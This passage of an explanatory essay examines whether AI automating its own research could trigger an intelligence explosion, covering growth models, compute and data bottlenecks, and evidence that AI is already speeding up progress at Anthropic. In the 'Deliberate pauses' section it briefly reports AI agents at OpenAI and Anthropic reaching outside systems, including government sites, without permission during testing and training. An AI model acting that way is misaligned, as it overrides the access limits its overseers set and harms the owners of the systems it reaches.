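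Trammell therefore adds the ability to divide and coordinate research as a separate factor. Even if λ/β is above 1, the outcome depends on how quickly this ability improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth of research effort, the explosion happens as in the standard model.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
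- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

If λ/β is below 1, there is no explosion on fixed inputs in this model either. Historical estimates of the returns to research can therefore be strong evidence against an explosion, but they can't establish that one would happen, because human research teams never grew fast enough to show how well a million researchers could work together. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

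### Faster than exponential without becoming infinite

When λ is larger than β, Jones's law with AI labour implies that *A* reaches infinity on a particular date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Few if any researchers expect *A* to become infinite in reality, and Ord argues that the result is less robust than it looks, even as an approximation, because it assumes that improvements feed back continuously.

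In practice, AI systems have to finish an improvement before they benefit from it. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the *generation time*. If this time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* can't become infinite in that time.

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and its rate of improvement is *A*² per generation time. If *A* improves continuously, it becomes infinite after exactly one generation time. If the laboratory has to complete each generation before starting the next, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth generation. In that case, *A* grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every step.

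A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord describes a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. But if generation times shrank in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., their sum would grow without limit and there would be no singularity, no matter how large the gain in each generation.

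Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An agent can rewrite its own prompts and tools in seconds, but that soon stops helping if the model underneath stays the same. Better initial training takes months, and a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He considers it plausible that an explosion would go through these phases:

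1. Progress is exponential at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth gets faster and faster.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and progress is exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. AI approaches some limit, such as what current chips or training data allow, and progress levels off.

The absence of a singularity might make little difference to outside observers. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. It would increase roughly 310-fold within a year. Ord notes that this growth wouldn't approach infinity at a fixed date, though people who know the standard model might assume it would. He also warns that a steady tenfold speedup, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of human progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

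Ord's analysis also implies that meeting the condition of Cunningham and colleagues, a product above 1, would be evidence only that progress is accelerating now. Whether the acceleration continues depends on how the product and the generation time change later, which can't be determined from measurements over a short period. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, which they could do without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

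### When AI also pays for more chips

All of these models can hold the stock of chips fixed, but better AI earns money that can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of feedback. The first connects fields of research. AI that designs better chips gives software researchers more computing power, and the better software they write can speed up chip design. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research.

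Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if each is too weak alone, as with Burtsev's laboratories. Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors automated. The model reached a singularity within six years. Given Ord's objection, six years is better understood as the time by which growth would be extremely fast and the model would no longer apply.

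Cunningham and colleagues extend their own condition in the same way. Acceleration sustains itself if the sum of three terms exceeds 1:

- the original feedback through better algorithms
- the feedback through extra spending on training compute and data
- the feedback through extra spending on experiments and on running AI researchers.

They don't estimate the new terms, but their other figures suggest how much these could matter. If the first term is 0.56, the other two must add at least 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Capability responds to training compute with the same elasticity of 6.5, so the total would reach 1 if each extra ECI point led a laboratory to spend about 7% more on training compute (0.07 × 6.5 is about 0.46).

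AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over about 16 months, so at that rate revenue grew about 9% per point. If spending on training grew at the same rate, the total would be above 1 even if the software feedback were not strong enough alone.

This example illustrates what the condition requires, and it probably exaggerates the effect. Revenue also rises as customers get used to existing models, and laboratories pay for much of their computing power with money that investors could stop providing. One laboratory can buy more chips without greatly changing their price, but when all laboratories try to buy more, they compete for what the factories can produce. The feedback through the whole economy is weaker still. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8% over three years.

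Economic feedback is also slower than software feedback. A laboratory can use a better algorithm in its next training run, but to turn more revenue into computing power, it has to order chips, wait for them to be made, and have them running in a data centre with enough electricity. Economic feedback could sustain an acceleration that better algorithms couldn't sustain alone, but that acceleration would be more likely to take years than months.

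## What could slow or stop the feedback loop?

Even if AI does all of a laboratory's research, the laboratory still needs chips to test ideas and train models, training data, and a way to tell whether an idea worked. It also needs electricity, money and permission to continue. A shortage of computing power is the most serious threat to a takeoff driven by software alone, because improvements in algorithms may have depended on ever larger experiments and training runs. The case that a data shortage would stop the loop is weaker.

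### Computing power for experiments

An AI system might propose a thousand new training methods in an afternoon, but the laboratory has to test them, and tests use chips. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. Suppose research labour and computing power have equal weight, both equal 1 today, and the elasticity is 0.5. Research effort is then

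1 / (0.5/labour + 0.5/compute).

If AI multiplies labour by 100 and computing power stays the same, research effort rises to 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98. With unlimited labour it reaches 2 and can't go any higher. The limit rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | about 32 times |
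| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. They consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

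The estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power use data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. The firms bought so much more of it per employee that salaries shrank as a share of combined spending on the two, which implies an elasticity of about 2.6. But the leading models also grew. If researchers have to test ideas on models of nearly that size, the relevant input is the number of such experiments, and the price of each one rose faster than salaries. Under this assumption the estimate is −0.1. The economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

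Neither number deserves much weight. Both come from 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third figure comes from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year, and experiments used the other 90%.

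Davidson replies to the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics often borrow elasticities from industries such as manufacturing, where studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital. Automated research could change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Those studies also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a laboratory would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. He therefore finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold. This is a judgement based on conversations with researchers, not a measurement.

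Davidson also argues that experiments need less computing power as algorithms improve. If a laboratory halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Sceptics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are useful. But those runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so the number of such experiments has fallen, and Davidson sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed as a result. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case the shortage of computing power would have little effect until a late stage. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software could multiply effective training compute (computing power times algorithmic efficiency) by 100,000 in under a year without more chips.

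An elasticity of exactly 1 removes the limit in the table, but fixed computing power could still prevent acceleration. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give computing power a weight of about two-thirds in research effort, based on its share of spending. Their growth rates for OpenAI since late 2022 imply returns to research of about 0.96. If chips are fixed and experiments keep needing as much computing power, only the third of research effort that comes from labour can grow. The effective returns then fall to about 0.32, and acceleration needs more than 1. If the computing power needed per experiment falls as fast as AI labour grows, both inputs effectively grow and this reduction disappears. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how large an experiment has to be before researchers can learn from it.

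Ho and Whitfill propose that a laboratory test this by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also want to know how often an improvement that works in a small model works in a large one, though the largest such tests would cost as much as a leading model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper methods, such as using AI agents in place of human teams, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Recent theory hasn't answered the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves shortages of training and experimental compute to future research.

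### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Davidson's point about the past decade assumes that algorithms improved because researchers had good ideas, but they may have improved largely because training runs got bigger.

One study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced the computing power needed by less than half. Even when they added estimates from other research for inventions they couldn't test, the combined reduction was by a factor of less than 100.

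Much of the rest seems to come from inventions that help more as models grow. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM in small training runs and 29 times as efficient in somewhat larger ones. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 training runs gives a gain of about 350 times. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and data multiplies the gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.

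If training runs had stayed at their 2012 size, the Transformer would have brought a much smaller gain. A laboratory that automated its research on a fixed stock of chips might be in a similar position. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. If AI researchers raise *A* to 1,000, capability is still 100, because the chips can't make use of the better algorithms. Doubling *T* to 20 would then raise capability to 400.

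The reality is probably less extreme. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit growing training runs because their training runs were growing, and with a fixed supply of chips they would have reason to look for other kinds. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm that is transformative at large scale can look unremarkable at small scale, which weakens Davidson's suggestion that laboratories could learn what they need from smaller experiments.

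The reconstruction extrapolates a long way from its experiments, which used models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the values a model learns in training). Its results are also sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with size. It stops in 2023, before the arrival of models that reason at length. By one estimate, those models brought a gain equivalent to using ten times as much computing power for initial training.

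Even a partial dependence on scale could stop the acceleration. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithms would improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve the returns to research. The estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, for example, would fall to 0.7, and progress would slow down. The article is generally sympathetic to the idea of a software intelligence explosion, but it says this "could very plausibly block" one.

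### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Better training data can look like a better algorithm, since both let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argues that data explains a large fraction of recent gains. He counts few truly algorithmic improvements with a massive effect. The main one is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which also depends on having good problems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) also suggests that data quality may explain much of the improvement in software.

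Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim by combining each year's public model designs with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. In small training runs, six years of better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better designs by a factor of 3.7. This is compatible with the large role Gundlach and colleagues give to the Transformer, because the 2019 design was already a Transformer and the runs were too small to show much benefit from inventions that depend on scale. Patel and Han also caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

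If developers made most of their gains by selecting better text from the internet, they will eventually run out of text to select. That would slow human researchers too, and it isn't obvious that a million AI researchers could do much about it. But agents could automate data selection by training many small models on different selections and comparing the results.

Forethought expects two further difficulties. Developers now pay experts to demonstrate their work and turn existing software into practice tasks, but once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. Little will also have been written about new techniques. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, but there would be almost none about a method that an AI system invented last week. The next model might therefore be worse at using methods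 invented by AI than those invented by people.

The article argues that data problems would slow every step by about the same proportion, so the steps would still get shorter. In the earlier example, where successive doublings of efficiency take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and so on, the total never exceeds eight months. If data problems made each step 50% longer, the limit would be twelve months. But if the burden grew by 50% with every step, each doubling would take 12.5% longer than the one before, and progress would slow down. The article's view that data problems would less than double the length of an explosion depends on the burden not growing like this. There is little evidence about that yet, because few fields have training data much better than what human experts produce.

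### Easy gains and work that is hard to check

A laboratory can test in minutes whether a change makes a program run faster. Testing a new model design may take a large training run, and finding out whether a line of research is worthwhile may take five years. Agents should therefore help most with improvements that can be tested quickly and with little compute.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks apples but can reach only the lower branches. If people have been picking, the robot quickly adds a lot of apples, but a second robot of the same height finds few left within reach. A summary of the model, *An apple picking model for AI R and D*, very roughly estimates that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem about as far as a month of professional work would, after which they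 needed a stronger model or better tools.

Progress of this kind comes in jumps. Suppose a new model arrives every four months and each one adds a month's worth of improvement to what people achieve. The laboratory then makes five months of progress every four months, which is useful, but the rate stays constant. Progress accelerates only if each model finds enough improvements that earlier models couldn't, so that the jumps get bigger or closer together. Running more copies of the current model doesn't achieve that, which limits the advantage of copying agents cheaply. Some areas also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

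The same difference in how easily work can be checked could cause progress in AI research to diverge from progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely to be confined to narrow abilities, such as programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, than to extend to broad ones. A computer can score an agent's attempts at narrow tasks and use the scores for further training, but it can't easily score a negotiation or a decision about which research question matters. We might then see solutions to famous mathematical problems and new materials from computational chemistry while messier work progresses slowly.

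Such a split could also weaken the feedback loop, because not all AI research can be checked. Agents might keep making training cheaper without finding the ideas that would let a model learn efficiently in an unfamiliar workplace.

Forethought disagrees about how long the split would last, and guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. The program AlphaZero used one learning method to master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. An AI researcher inside a data centre might likewise discover a learning method that works for many jobs it had never seen. If a thousand people in an occupation then recorded their work for four months, the system would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

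AlphaZero is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the rules of chess and Go determine exactly who won. A method that transfers between them may still fail in jobs that lack such a clear measure of success. The Transformer is a better example, since researchers designed it for text and it also works for images, sound and robot control. The plan also depends on firms sharing records of how their staff work, which many currently refuse to do. Forethought expects payment and exclusive contracts to persuade them, but concedes that legal barriers and employees' resistance could delay such deals.

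### Chips, power and money

By definition, a software intelligence explosion happens on a fixed stock of chips, so a shortage of new ones can't directly prevent it. But chip supply affects how soon AI can do all the research, and it matters throughout the explosion if better algorithms depend on larger training runs.

The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, while training compute grows four- to fivefold. Developers can make up the difference by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run or by making the run longer, but they cannot keep increasing either for many years.

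Chip production is still expanding quickly. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in a year, to $96.2 billion in the quarter to late July 2026, according to Fortune (*Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, 2026). Power may be harder to expand. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. If a training run used all of that power today and training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, a run two years later would need about 19 gigawatts, assuming the same chips and training time. More efficient chips and training across several sites would reduce the power needed at any one site.

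Local opposition also delays data centre construction, but cancellations on the current scale do not come close to stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. By comparison, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that those four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in one year.

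The growth in spending is harder to sustain. Spending of $725 billion is about 0.6% of world output. If it rose by 77% a year for another five years, it would reach about $12.6 trillion, roughly a tenth of today's world output. By then, AI would have to have greatly enlarged the economy, or investors would have to believe that it soon would. This is the main reason to expect growth in computing power to slow within a few years unless AI brings in far more revenue than it does now.

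### Deliberate pauses

People can also decide to slow down. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their work after their AI agents had reached outside systems without permission during tests and training.

OpenAI reported pausing part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts, for two weeks in August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In late September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company also shelved a model planned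 for release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

These pauses show that companies can stop despite commercial rivalry. But the companies were responding to particular failures, and each chose its own terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a more systematic approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

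The US government opposes slowing down. President Trump promised never to hold AI back, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On the same day, 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. Official positions can change after a serious incident. The administration had taken a hands-off approach before Claude Mythos, and Cunningham and colleagues think its reaction to that model is a reason to take political barriers more seriously.

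Without a shared rule, a company that pauses has to consider what its competitors will do in the meantime. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead, according to Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Stronger feedback would make this problem worse. In a two-week pause, a laboratory whose algorithmic efficiency doubles once a year loses about 4% of a doubling, but it would lose almost a whole doubling if efficiency doubled every 15 days.

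## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far, but it covers only one laboratory, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

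Other evidence bears less directly on the pace of progress. Most of it comes from AI companies, which publish how much of their work AI does, how well it performs on research tasks, and how much more productive their employees feel. Any of these figures can rise sharply while models improve no faster than before.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

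These self-reported figures are hard to reconcile. If output per engineer rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers probably don't write more code by hand than they used to. The other 20% includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's work that Anthropic's records miss.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic hadn't planned to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes didn't bring its next model four years closer.

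In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but it didn't reach AL5 in any area.

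Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work, and that laboratories have no standard method for such ratings.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, we can't calculate from it how much faster research goes. If it is a share of working time, and AI saves people all of that time but none elsewhere, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work that AI leads.

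Similarly, the share of OpenAI's research computing power that its coding agents use has increased a hundredfold, but most of that computing power may still go to other work, such as experiments. If the agents' share went from 0.1% to 10%, for example, 90% would still go elsewhere. The increase is good evidence that OpenAI finds its agents useful, since it could have used those chips for something else, but it doesn't measure what the agents achieved.

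### What agents achieve on research tasks

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

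The comparison between models is more informative than the number 52, which depends on how inefficient the original program was. Anthropic warns against reading that number as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already spent years optimising the programs that train leading models, so there is less left to gain.

Agents are less impressive at other parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Such results are hard to put on a common scale. In July 2026, METR published the *expenditure horizon*, an attempt to measure optimisation ability, and applied it to NanoGPT, a small program for training language models.

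Anthropic also let a group of agents run a whole AI safety project on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

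Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. It rated the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and those from Mythos Preview better in 64%.

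In these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions about 42% of the time. The test shows that models are getting better at this kind of judgement, but researchers still seem to be better.

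In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's own measurements show that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

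Outside researchers have found a similar split between carrying out research and judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, the agents failed a test of complete research on questions whose answers they couldn't look up.

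### How much faster researchers work

To measure AI's effect on productivity, METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each listed real tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* explains that most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and that the developers recorded their screens as they worked.

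Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown in the trial is weak evidence about current agents, which are far more capable, and about people working on unfamiliar code. But developers in the trial also overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5, which still matters because nearly all later productivity estimates rely on what people believe.

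METR has since collected more data on how AI affects developers (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), but its follow-up had a selection problem. A trial like this needs people to do some of their tasks without AI. If those who benefit most refuse to take part, or leave out tasks they would hate to do without AI, the trial misses the cases where AI saves the most time and underestimates the gain. The problem gets worse as the tools improve, so rigorous trials become harder to run as their results become more important.

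Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own estimates. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times mentioned earlier come from METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers. The fourfold figure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview is the median answer from 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. In March 2026, the company asked them how much they produced with the model compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. If the respondents overestimated by the same factor as the developers in METR's trial, the true gain was a little under threefold.

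By October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what employees had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The estimates came from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

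### How an eightfold coding gain can become a 9% gain in progress

Even accurate productivity figures would overstate how much faster AI improves. A researcher might spend half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 hours, so the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done.

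Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, as in the earlier calculation, 1.8 times as much labour multiplies research effort by about 1.2 (1.8^(1/3)). Algorithmic efficiency would then improve about 1.2 times as fast.

But models also get better because developers train them with more computing power. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, training compute grows 4.5-fold, and a doubling of either has the same effect on capability. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for about 42% of progress. If algorithmic progress becomes 1.2 times as fast and compute growth doesn't change, overall progress is only about 8% faster.

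The same calculation for the self-reported gains gives much larger effects:

| Gain in researchers' output | Gain in research effort | Pace of progress in AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (coding 8 times as fast) | 1.2 times | 1.09 times |
| 4 times (March 2026 poll) | 1.6 times | 1.25 times |
| 12 times (October 2026 polls) | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |

An employee could therefore honestly report a twelvefold gain while the company's models improve only one and a half times as fast. But the results depend on the weight of one third. The effect would be larger if AI chose better experiments, because that would make the same chips more productive. The calculation also ignores the duplicated effort that comes with adding researchers, and including it would make the effect smaller.

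The number of lines merged at Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with the example. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if other work strictly limits how much code people can use, faster coding can't raise code output beyond a certain point. For someone who used to spend half their time on coding, the limit is twice the old output. Anthropic's output per engineer rose eightfold, so either the other work limits people less than the example assumes, or much of the extra code adds little. One reader of his analysis suggests that when code takes less effort to write, a team can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

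### METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace

METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly. From August to October 2026, it had access to data on Anthropic's training, computing power and unreleased models. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, which also uses other evidence, is that progress on well-specified tasks has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

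METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, which could have had the same effect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from the use of AI, which METR considers very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, somewhat more than the 1.5 times that the calculation above gives for a twelvefold gain in output. AI mostly helped people with their research and made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these would soon become more important.

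METR says its estimate could be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

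The redactions make the attribution to AI especially hard to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

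Both organisations have interests that could affect the result. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might have wanted its progress to seem fast. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's earlier public risk report, in August, understated the acceleration.

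Anthropic's estimates also rose over the autumn. In September, it had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 raised this to 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

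Even with a doubled pace, the acceleration might not sustain itself. That depends on whether each further ECI point adds about 15% to research effort, and METR's estimate of the overall pace can't show whether it does.

### Why public models show less acceleration

Scores for the best publicly available models don't show a doubling in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's index put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the best score would have risen by about 28 points over those 13 months instead of 17.

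Both findings could be correct. METR measured one company, and its data include three models that finished training between July and October 2026 and couldn't be tested by anyone outside the company. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace hadn't otherwise changed. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. But those models are few and recent, and Anthropic's version of the index may favor whatever Anthropic has worked on most. If Anthropic releases models of similar ability, Epoch AI can test whether the acceleration also appears on an index that Anthropic doesn't control.

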